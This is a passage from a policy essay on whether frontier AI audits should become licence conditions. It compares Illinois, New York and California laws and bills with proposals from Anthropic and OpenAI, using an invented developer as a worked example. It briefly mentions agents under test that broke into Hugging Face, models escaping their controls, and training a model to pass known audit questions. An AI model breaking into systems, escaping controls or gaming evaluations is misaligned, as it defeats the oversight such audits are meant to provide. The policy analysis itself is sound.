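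Suppose a more careful rival promises to install filters before releasing any model that scores 100 or more. Its model scores 110, but it installs the filters a week after release. The rival's auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty, although the rival's model now has filters and Larkfield's has none. A company that expects such an audit has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

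### New York's law and the bills to change it

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require an audit. Accounts of it conflict because the text changed several times. Both the original and the amended "A" version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an annual independent audit, in wording very close to what Illinois later adopted.

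Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's note on the New York act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, lists an annual audit among the requirements. However, the note cites the "A" version of the act and warns that agreed amendments might remove the audit. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, the amending bill, identifies the text that Hochul signed as a later "B" version and replaces it completely. Hochul signed this replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the replacement's ten sections requires an audit, and like SB 53, it requires only disclosure about the use of outside examiners.

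State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to restore an outside check. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), followed in July and went to committee.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York S. 10373 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Compliance with the framework, whether the framework is clear enough to check, whether redactions were proper, and whether the developer's statements match the findings |
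| Who may do the work | Any competent firm without a financial interest | Until 2029, any firm without a financial stake; after that, only firms the state has accredited |
| Access | Whatever is reasonably necessary | The same, with the state to set the level by regulation |
| Who publishes the summary | The developer | The verifier |
| Can the state read the full report? | No explicit right | Yes, on request |
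| Does release depend on the result? | No | No |

The New York bill would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois law. A verifier that reviews the redactions could catch a developer hiding a breach, and a vague framework would at least lead to a published complaint. But Larkfield would still pass because its framework is clear.

The 2025 drafts of New York's RAISE Act would have caught Larkfield, even though their audit clause was almost the same as the one in Illinois. In both, the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this section". In the New York drafts, that section also required developers to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. The auditor would therefore have had to consider whether Larkfield's safeguards were good enough. The Illinois law has no such safety standard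 for an auditor to check. The New York drafts also required the safety plan to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the company had followed it.

Gounardes has proposed a partial replacement for that standard. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a state office would write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office could, for example, require companies to test models that do not refuse questions. The bill was still in committee in June. Even if both of Gounardes's bills passed, the verifier's tasks would not include checking the framework against the new standards, so the state office would presumably have to do that itself.

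The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill, defines an assessment as a review by a licensed independent verification organization of the "adequacy" of a developer's framework, along with its governance and its monitoring of risk. The Illinois legislature did not require an audit of whether a safety plan is good enough, but Congress could add one by passing such a bill. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency finds that the federal law has equivalent or stricter rules on incident reports and independent audits, and deals with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Breaking the federal rules would then also violate the Illinois act.

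## How an audit could become a condition of a licence

In Illinois, a developer will be able to keep selling a model even if an audit finds serious problems, because the right to sell does not depend on the audit's findings. A licence would make it depend on them. Under a licensing system, the state forbids an activity except by applicants who meet stated conditions, and it can revoke their permission. Legislators could require an audit to get a licence, to keep one, or both.

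### What counts as a licence

An official who issues licences can refuse an applicant on the merits, for example because its product is dangerous, while an official who registers companies only checks that the form is complete and takes the fee. The disclosure statement that Illinois requires of large developers works like a registration, even though it is unlawful to operate without the statement.

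The general business licence that many cities require is also mostly a registration. A bakery gets one by giving the city its name and address and paying a fee, and the city doesn't check the quality of its bread. If a state required AI companies to file an audit report with their applications for such a licence, the clerk could confirm that the report was included but would have no standard for judging it. Refusing the licence would shut down the company's other operations, such as payroll, along with its models, and a developer with no office in the state might not need a local business licence at all. Legislators can avoid these problems by creating a special AI licence for particular models or activities, but they would also have to create an office with staff who can evaluate an audit.

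Product approval applies to a product rather than a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner and separately certifies the airline that flies it. Certification by itself is a finding that something meets a standard. A company without a certificate can usually keep selling unless a law requires one. When a legal duty is backed by fines, a company that breaches it can still operate lawfully, however often it is fined.

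Proposals for AI can blur these differences. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compared frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", but American law treats the three differently. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, and an aircraft maker needs approval of its design. A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the government can force a recall later. Amodei took the FAA as his main example, which suggests approval before release.

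### New York's licensing bill

Legislators in New York have drafted a complete licensing scheme for AI, but it does not include an audit. A. 3356, the New York State Legislature's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, would forbid anyone to operate a "high-risk" AI system in the state without a licence from the secretary of state. An advisory council would send the secretary non-binding recommendations on applications. The secretary would chair the council, and its other members would be four people from the AI industry and 11 state officials, including the health commissioner and the head of the state police. It would have no seat for an independent AI safety researcher. Licence fees would vary with the size of the business and the risk it poses, and would have to cover the full cost of running the licensing system.

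The bill classifies systems as high-risk by what they do, regardless of the computing power used to build them. Its list includes software that diagnoses patients, steers vehicles, trades shares, scores borrowers or profiles people for advertising, so the bill would cover far more businesses than the handful under California's SB 53. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, would probably need a licence for its general-purpose model too, because the definition includes any system with capabilities that can cause significant harm.

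The application requires little information about safety. The applicant gives the names of its officers, under oath, and describes the known general uses of the system. The secretary can refuse a licence if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" do not inspire confidence. A reputable company with a dangerous model could pass that test. After issuing the licence, the secretary would examine the system's source code and results from time to time, and could make binding recommendations.

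The bill would require every licensed operator to set up an "ethics and risk management board", which is the closest thing in the bill to an auditor. The board would need at least five members, none of them officers or directors of the operator, though other employees could apparently serve. Each year it would report to the secretary on every possible use of the system, however unlikely, which would be impossible for a general-purpose model. A member who misrepresented the risks could face six months in jail and a $500 fine. To make an audit a condition of the licence, legislators would have to replace the board with an independent auditor and require the report with the application, before the system goes into use.

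### The holder, the activity and the trigger

A licence can cover a company, a model or one use of a model. A company licence suits an audit of the company's security and decision-making, because all its models depend on them. A model licence suits tests of one system. If the state licenses a use, such as sorting patients in an emergency room, officials can judge the model against one job, but the hospital that applies may know nothing about how the developer trained the model. Under A. 3356, a company would get a licence with its first high-risk system and a supplemental licence for each additional one.

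Some proposals that mention licences would license only the auditors, not AI developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of SB 813, describes one such proposal, a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal center would license auditing organizations, which could lose their licences, and large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed auditor twice a year.

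The drafter must also decide which activity needs the licence. A licence to train a model has to be granted before the model exists, so an auditor can examine only the company's plans, security and conduct with earlier models. If the licence is for release, the auditor can test the model itself. A licence that covers only sales would not apply to a free chatbot or anything the company keeps for its own use. A. 3356 mostly requires a licence to operate a system, and requires one for development only in the case of autonomous weapons.

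Computing power is a convenient trigger for an audit because a company can estimate it before training starts. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay uses 10^25 operations, the same figure as California's AB 1. The framework suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what models can do, since developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. But somebody would then have to test each model's abilities to determine whether the audit requirement applied.

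### The finding and the decision

A licence law also has to specify what the auditor must find. If the developer only has to file a report, a company whose audit found serious problems can still get its licence. If the auditor must find that the developer followed its own framework, Larkfield would qualify despite its badly chosen threshold. A stricter law could require the model to meet a state standard, or require the auditor to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. But somebody would first have to write that standard or decide how much risk the public should bear.

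Audits often produce mixed findings, so officials need the power to grant a licence with restrictions. They could let Larkfield release its model only with filters on, or only to customers whose identities it has checked.

If the auditor's conclusion determines whether a developer gets a licence, a private firm can keep a product off the market, and the developer will want a way to challenge the firm. If an official decides, the audit is evidence, and the official needs staff who can question it. In Larkfield's case, the staff would have to notice that refusals were counted as wrong answers in the reassuring score of 140 out of 200.

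The law should also settle what happens when officials miss their deadline. Under A. 3356, the secretary has 30 business days to rule on a modification or upgrade and can take up to 30 more. If the secretary does not answer in time, the change counts as approved. This protects companies from a slow office, but an understaffed office would approve changes that nobody had examined.

### Suspension, renewal and appeal

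Under A. 3356, a licence would last until the operator gave it up or the secretary suspended or revoked it, although other clauses mention renewal fees. The lack of an expiry date would be a serious flaw in an audit-based licence, because a company could rely on a 2027 audit to keep operating in 2032, after replacing every model the auditor saw.

The secretary could suspend or revoke a licence if the operator broke the law, failed to report or pay, or knowingly connected its system to an uncertified one. The secretary could also do so if new facts emerged that would clearly have justified refusing the original application. In cases of substantial public risk, the secretary could suspend a licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing. A separate emergency clause would allow a suspension until revocation proceedings finished.

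A company would normally get at least 15 days' notice of a hearing, where it could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. It would then have 30 days to appeal in writing, but the appeal would go to the department that had made the decision. Given what a frontier developer could lose, its lawyers would probably want to go straight to court.

People may already depend on a model when its developer loses its licence. If Larkfield had to shut its model down on a Friday, a hospital that used it to read scans would have to manage without it on Monday. The state could let existing customers continue for 90 days and bar new ones, but whatever danger led to the suspension would also continue. A. 3356 requires each licensee to have controls that can stop the system safely and indefinitely, but it provides no transition period for customers.

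### Blocking a release without a licence

In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first supported disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules, he argued, might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, including a power to block releases.

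The framework that accompanied the essay is more cautious than the comparison with airplanes suggests. It would cover developers that exceed the computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The framework's main option for blocking models would then let a government agency act if it found one of four violations:

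- the developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards

The third item would give developers a good reason to cooperate, because a superficial evaluation would count against them.

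The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying more models until the developer corrected the violation. It could restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. To prevent abuse of these powers, Anthropic suggests lawmakers might require the agency to go to court for any remedy, or bar it from acting on its own judgment of risk. Anthropic presents all these measures as options and says governments could start with a lighter version.

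Under Anthropic's options, a release would be lawful until it was stopped. To stop it, the agency would have to establish a violation, and perhaps persuade a judge, while the model might already be on sale. A licence would instead place the burden of delay on the developer, which could not sell the model until officials approved it. Anthropic's proposal is still much stronger than the one OpenAI published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment.

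By the autumn Amodei wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of frontier development.

California's AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it, Newsweek reported. However, developers would make this assessment themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan mentions no state approval in her summary, so a company could perhaps release a model the day after completing its assessment.

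The bill's strongest duties, including state-assigned evaluators, would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, even if they have no revenue. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan describes the state's emergency orders as a way to contain such an incident or disclose information about it, so an order would usually come after something had gone wrong.

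So far legislatures have preferred weaker measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state proposals won little support, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

### Four models in seven weeks

Review times matter most when a developer releases models in quick succession. Suppose Larkfield has four models, ready for sale in weeks 0, 2, 5 and 7. The first is slightly better than a model it already sells, the second is a smaller and cheaper version, and the third is for programmers. The fourth is far more capable than the others.

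In this example, an audit and a licensing decision together take six weeks, the same as the 30 business days that A. 3356 allows for a modification. That is long enough for a quick level 1 audit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The table compares a separate licence for each model with a licence for the company. Under the company licence, Larkfield must give two weeks' notice of each new model, and only a major change needs the six-week review.

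| Model | Ready | On sale: licence per model, enough auditors | On sale: licence per model, one audit team | On sale: company licence with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement | Week 0 | Week 6 | Week 6 | Week 2 |
| Smaller version | Week 2 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 4 |
| Programmers' version | Week 5 | Week 11 | Week 18 | Week 7 |
| Much more capable model | Week 7 | Week 13 | Week 24 | Week 13 |

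With enough auditors, a licence for each model would delay every release by six weeks but would not otherwise slow Larkfield down. If there were only one team, models would queue for audits, and the most capable would wait 17 weeks. At this pace, Larkfield would finish about 22 models in a year, but the team could examine only eight. Qualified auditors are scarce, so a queue is likely, especially if several developers need the same people.

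A deeper audit would take longer. A. 3356 gives the secretary 180 business days, or 36 weeks, to review a "rewrite", a change large enough to produce a new version of a system. In that time, Larkfield would finish about 15 newer models before it could sell the one under review. With the longest extension, the review would take about 14 months. A wholly new system would need a supplemental licence, and the bill sets no deadline for deciding on one.

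Audits at fixed intervals avoid the queue, but developers can release and withdraw models between them. At Larkfield's pace, about 11 models would go on sale between two of the six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's framework. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal for independent evaluations every four months. About seven models would still go on sale between those evaluations.

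A company licence with notice suits this pace best. The audit team can spend its six weeks on the model that matters most and study Larkfield's security and management during the rest of the year. The weakness of this licence is that somebody has to decide what counts as a major change, and the developer will usually make the first judgment. Legislators could borrow Anthropic's test, which would require a new safety document when a model is materially more capable in a risk area than any the developer has deployed, or when the developer deploys a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards.

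A developer could get around that rule by making small changes. Suppose a rise of ten points on a test of weapons knowledge counts as major, and Larkfield releases models that score 100, 108, 116, 124 and 132. No step reaches ten points, yet the last model scores 32 points above the first. The law could prevent this by measuring each change from the last model that an auditor examined. If that was the first model, the one that scored 116 would need a full review.

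The state would also have to be willing to suspend a company's licence. That could stop all of the company's products at once, so officials might hesitate to do it over a fault in one model. They would need the power to suspend permission for that model alone.

### Tuned versions of a licensed model

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Suppose Larkfield's licensed model refuses 95 of an auditor's 100 dangerous requests. A small software company fine-tunes it on medical notes to sell to clinics, and the new version refuses only 60 of the same requests. The software company is far below any threshold for large developers, and Larkfield did not make the new version.

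A. 3356 would handle this case badly, because it regulates changes to source code. Fine-tuning may alter billions of weights without changing a line of code. If officials treated the weights as code, the change might need approval as a modification. But the bill exempts "updates", including changes meant to improve performance, and the software company would surely call its version an update.

A better rule would base coverage on what the new version does. The licence could cover a fine-tuned version only if the version still refused at least 90 of the 100 requests. Larkfield could make each version available for this test if customers did their fine-tuning on its servers. The auditor or the state would have to run the test, because Larkfield could train its models to pass if it knew the questions.

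### Models that people have already downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them. If the state later revokes the licence, websites can remove the weights, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

A. 3356 treats a platform that hosts publicly accessible code as the operator, so officials would know whom to order to take the code down. The bill defines code as "uncontained" when so many people have copied it that controlling its use is practically impossible. Releasing high-risk source code so that it becomes uncontained would be a felony if done willfully and a misdemeanor if done negligently, unless the secretary had authorized the release in writing.

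A licence for an open-weight model therefore has nearly all its effect before the weights are published. An official might accept some uncertainty about a model that runs on Larkfield's servers, because Larkfield could withdraw it within hours. The same uncertainty should matter much more if Larkfield wants to publish the weights. The auditor should also test the model without its safeguards, since people who download it may be able to remove them.

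### Models that never leave the company

Larkfield might keep its most capable model for its own researchers, who use it to write software and design the next model. A licence for sale or public release would not cover this use, although the model could still escape its controls or help an employee commit a crime. A. 3356 might apply, because it covers systems in private use that are performing their intended functions. AB 1 would require a risk assessment before internal use. Its companion, SB 27, would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research, according to Newsweek. Mowshowitz, who supports SB 27, expects it could seriously slow progress in AI capabilities.

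A licence for internal use would have to define when that use begins. An auditor cannot test a model that nobody may run, so the law would have to allow some testing before the state grants a licence. But OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A law that exempted all testing would not have covered that incident, so the exemption should apply only to tests in a secure environment that an auditor has already checked.

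## Is a licence better than a fine? The argument and the objections

Unlike a fine, a licence delays every model it covers, including the harmless ones. Supporters of a licence therefore have to show that punishing developers afterwards is not enough. The idea of licensing advanced models goes back at least to 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed it, as Lawfare reported at the time.

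The argument has five premises:

1. AI could cause harm that nobody can undo or pay for afterwards.
2. Competition leads developers to release some models too early.
3. Fines are too small to change this.
4. An audit tells the state something it would not otherwise know.
5. The state can act on what it learns, and would.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If bigger fines would work, for example, the state does not need to require a licence. If audits reveal little, officials will grant and refuse licences almost at random.

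### Harm that nobody can pay for

After most accidents, a court can order the company responsible to compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. This fails when the victims are dead or the damage exceeds everything the company owns. In its markup of the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology judged that disclosure and liability could work for most of the framework but were the weakest point in its design for dealing with catastrophes, because liability after a biological attack or a loss of control "does not undo the event".

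Opponents can answer that no such catastrophe has happened. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting but concedes that the catastrophic effects are still theoretical. He adds that the capabilities, especially in hacking, are not. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a new model would have helped researchers find a treatment or a bank close a security hole, a six-week wait harms the people who would have benefited, even if nobody can identify them.

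Despite these objections, the premise holds for weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. It gives little support to a scheme as broad as New York's A. 3356, which would also license software that scores borrowers. If a lender's software rejects people unfairly, a court can order the lender to compensate them.

### The pressure to release early

Suppose Larkfield could spend another month on safeguards before it releases a model. Waiting would cost it $50 million in sales. The extra work would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, which would reduce the expected damage by $100 million. But Larkfield could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, so the work would reduce its own expected payments by only about $10 million. Larkfield would therefore do better by releasing now, although everyone else would be better off if it waited.

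OpenAI expects this pressure to grow. In the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology marked up, the company wrote that competition among developers and nations would increase as AI speeds up its own development.

Evidence that developers have released models too early is thinner. In June 2026 the federal government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news" and promised general availability "as fast as we can", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). That summer Anthropic also resumed sales of its Fable model, with tighter guardrails, after the government had forced it off the market. Both episodes are consistent with developers releasing too early, but neither proves that they did. Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House’s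 Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that nobody outside knows what had made the models too dangerous to release.

Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster would drive away customers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner opposes licensing partly on the ground that most frontier developers have already agreed to let a federal center test their models before launch. But a voluntary agreement restrains a company only as long as the company wants it to, and the most reckless developer has the least reason to sign one.

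### What it costs to get caught

The Illinois and New York laws allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot themselves sue under the Illinois act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the Attorney General's penalty is the main risk the act poses to a developer.

Suppose Larkfield earns $10 billion a year, skips a test it had promised to run, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected cost of a penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of being caught. A 30-day suspension would cost Larkfield 30/365 of its yearly revenue, or about $820 million.

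| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Fine for a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 30-day suspension of one model that brings in a tenth of revenue | $82 million | $8.2 million |
| Fine of 20% of California revenue, if California provides $2 billion | $400 million | $40 million |
| 30-day suspension of all sales | $820 million | $82 million |

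The expected cost of the first fine is less than the price of even a quick audit. Suppose skipping the test lets Larkfield release a model a week early, and the model adds $500 million a year to its revenue. The extra week is worth nearly $10 million. Larkfield would risk the $1 million fine for that, but not a suspension of all its sales. Better detection would not make the small fine an effective deterrent, since even a 90% chance of being caught raises its expected cost only to $900,000.

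These figures somewhat overstate the gap because they measure revenue, not profit. If half of Larkfield's revenue goes on computing and other costs that stop when sales stop, the full suspension costs it about $410 million. But customers who switch to a rival for a month may never return.

The best objection to this premise, also shown in the table, is that a legislature could raise the fine. A fine at the 20% rate, which comes from the ballot initiative for a California AI safety commission, would deter about half as much as a full suspension without stopping anyone's service. *Artificial Intelligence*, a platform from Katie Porter's 2026 campaign for governor of California, called for penalties that companies cannot simply budget for. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends serious criminal and civil penalties.

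The arithmetic therefore counts against small fines but doesn't show that a licence is better than a large one. A licence still has two advantages over even a very large fine. It can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must produce a satisfactory audit before it can sell. To collect a fine, the state must first discover the violation and prove it in court, and by then a developer that caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay.

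### What the state would learn

In the 1980s American Airlines extended its computerized booking program to other airlines. An audit found that the program always put American's flights at the top, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told congressional investigators that this preference was the whole competitive reason for building the system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) uses the case to show that outsiders can examine software and find what its owner would rather not disclose. But a rule for ranking flights is far easier to find than a hidden ability in a frontier model.

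Industry groups doubt that anyone can do the harder job yet. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors and the resources for complex audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, whose corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon, predicted in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that the audits in Illinois would be inconsistent and even meaningless.

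These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology identified similar gaps. It found no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and no settled method even for hacking and weapons. It added that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

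The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the industry letter as a reason to build the missing framework. California has since begun building it with AB 1405 and SB 813, although the July version of SB 813 gave the state until July 2027 just to set up the commission that would write the standards. In the meantime, a licence could depend on facts that auditors can already check, such as whether the developer ran its promised tests and secured its weights. These checks would be useful, but they would not show that the model is safe.

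### Whether a state would stop a large supplier

The threat of an $820 million suspension deters Larkfield only if Larkfield believes it. State officials would have to cut off hospitals, banks and perhaps their own agencies. If the company has its headquarters in the state, they would also put local jobs and tax revenue at risk.

The US government has shown that a government can get an AI model taken off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States, and Londoño reports that Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. They were unavailable for weeks. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have had this in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order. The government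 cleared that model for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the think tank cites.

The precedent applies only partly to a state. The federal government was using national security powers that no state has, and it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. A governor who depends on the industry's goodwill might act differently.

Even a small chance of suspension would outweigh the current fines. If Larkfield thought officials would carry out a full suspension in only one of every hundred cases they caught, its expected cost would be $820,000, about eight times the expected cost of the $1 million fine. But a company certain that officials would never suspend it would ignore the threat. A 30-day suspension of a single model is a smaller and more believable threat.

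Refusing to license a new model is easier still, because no hospital depends on it yet. This is probably the strongest practical argument for an audit before release. Officials who would never switch off a popular product may be willing to delay its successor by another month.

Regulators also need enough time to decide. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the federal evaluators missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that this rule would constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest. It suggested a time-limited extension instead, though that would help only if the state had enough staff to use the extra time.

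### Delay, cost and capture

Many opponents think AI moves too fast for official approval. AEI would start with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. President Trump shares some of this worry. According to a Hoover Institution working paper, he withdrew an ambitious draft order on AI testing because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The June order that replaced it ruled out mandatory licensing.

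Delay would hurt a startup with nothing on sale more than it would hurt Larkfield, which can go on selling its older models while it waits for approval. A startup that spends $10 million a month would spend about $14 million during a six-week review, or about $39 million if a shortage of auditors made it wait 17 weeks. The audit fee, perhaps $1 million, matters much less.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes audits and tests before release as a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup enters the frontier market. It says the harm depends on where the law sets its threshold and who pays. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt most startups, but a licence that used AB 1's threshold of $100 million a year in research spending would apply to the startup in this example. The state could reduce the harm by paying for a newcomer's first audit or moving it to the front of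 the queue, though moving it forward might delay the audit of a more dangerous model.

Large developers might even come to like a licence requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois audit requirement, which could reflect sincere concern for safety, a wish to burden smaller rivals, or both. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects capture, political favoritism and legal uncertainty from any agency with the power to approve models.

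Developers could capture the agency without any corruption. The agency needs people who have worked at frontier developers, because few others have the knowledge, and it needs the developers' help to design its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. It recommends that the public body publish its methods, keep the final say over their content and have outsiders validate them.

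The institute also wants public notice and comment before the rules change, and the industry agrees. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 did not say whether the commission would have to follow the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure. The chamber also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought more staff or expert working groups might solve this. A licence limited to frontier models would need a much narrower range of expertise.

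Political abuse is a more serious danger, because an official who can block a dangerous model can also block one from a disfavored company. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Yet the Center for American Progress and Londoño both direct their strongest criticism at the unwritten federal system of 2026. Londoño considers it worse than a formal licence, under which officials would at least have to publish reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by legislators. A state would need to write those protections into its law to avoid the same criticism.

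### Conflicting rules and companies that leave

State lawmakers had introduced 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026, according to MultiState figures cited by the Center for American Entrepreneurship. The group warns of 50 inconsistent sets of rules. It also quotes Daniel Didech, the lead House sponsor of the Illinois law, as saying "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best. The Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), an interview with the economist Patrick McLaughlin, compares the problem to the many tolls on shipping along the Rhine in medieval Germany.

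The count of bills overstates the conflict because it includes AI bills of every kind. AEI's comparison of frontier laws covers only three states, and those laws have a common core. But conflicts would matter more under a licence. Suppose one state required auditors to file their test questions with a public agency, and another barred them from showing the questions to anyone. Larkfield could not use the same audit in both states, and it could not sell in either state without an audit.

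TechNet raised a similar objection to SB 813, pointing to similar but distinct proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The July amendments were meant to address it by directing the commission to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. States could do the same with licences, although CSIS found that states still disagree on key definitions and on which systems to cover.

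Thierer makes a different complaint in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, that California and New York would set policy for the whole country because companies would have to follow the strictest rules. If he is right, developers would face one demanding standard instead of 50 conflicting ones, and the objection would then be that voters in other states, such as Ohio, had no say in it.

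Whether developers would move away depends on what the licence covers. If California licensed only training, Larkfield could avoid the requirement by training its models in Nevada. But if the licence covered sales to Californians, Larkfield could avoid it only by giving up the California market, wherever its offices were. In the earlier example of a model worth $500 million a year, leaving a state with a fifth of Larkfield's customers would cost the company $100 million a year, while a six-week delay there would cost about $12 million.

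Larkfield would probably release the model everywhere else and let Californians wait. This would do little for their safety, because a criminal in Texas could use the model to attack a hospital in Los Angeles. A state's licence protects its residents from catastrophe only if the developer holds the model back everywhere or fixes the problem before releasing it anywhere. A developer might do that for a market as large as California's, but a small state could not count on it.

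### The alternatives to a licence

The least demanding alternative is disclosure alone. AEI favors it as a way to hold developers to their own safety commitments, and the Institute for Security and Technology considers it the part of OpenAI's blueprint that a government could set up fastest, because templates already exist. But the developer writes both the framework and the report on it, and chooses what to redact. The institute proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator.

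A second approach is voluntary verification. The group Fathom sponsored SB 813, under which designated auditors would judge whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum. Omidyar Network, a supporter, said the state would set the outcomes and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieve them. A developer would volunteer because a good result might win customers or help in court. Under the July amendments, a developer facing a lawsuit could cite its audit as relevant evidence, though not as a complete defense.

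Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar but compulsory plan, which they call regulatory markets. Developers would have to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators that compete for their business. Competition might produce better methods than a state agency could devise, but it might also reward the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to watch the results closely.

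A developer with a dangerous model can stay out of any voluntary scheme. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* therefore argues for voluntary checks on everyday risks and mandatory checks on catastrophic ones, with attorneys general able to go to court over a model that a verifier finds too dangerous to release. The White House has so far relied on promises, publishing a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leading companies in October. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions remained open.

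Liability with compulsory insurance would leave insurers to check developers' safeguards. If Larkfield had to carry $10 billion of cover, its insurer would want to inspect its safeguards and would charge more if they were weak. An insurer that refused cover would in effect be refusing a licence. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. Victims would still bear any damage above the $10 billion. Katie Porter's campaign proposed liability for single incidents that kill 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property, alongside mandatory audits. Legislators would still have to decide how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether passing an audit protects the developer from liability.

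Some critics would regulate the industries that use AI as well as the developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, considers managing risk in those industries as important as managing frontier models. Industry rules suit a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, but they do nothing about a thief who steals a model's weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. It suggests regulating large developers as companies, which is closer to the company licence described earlier.

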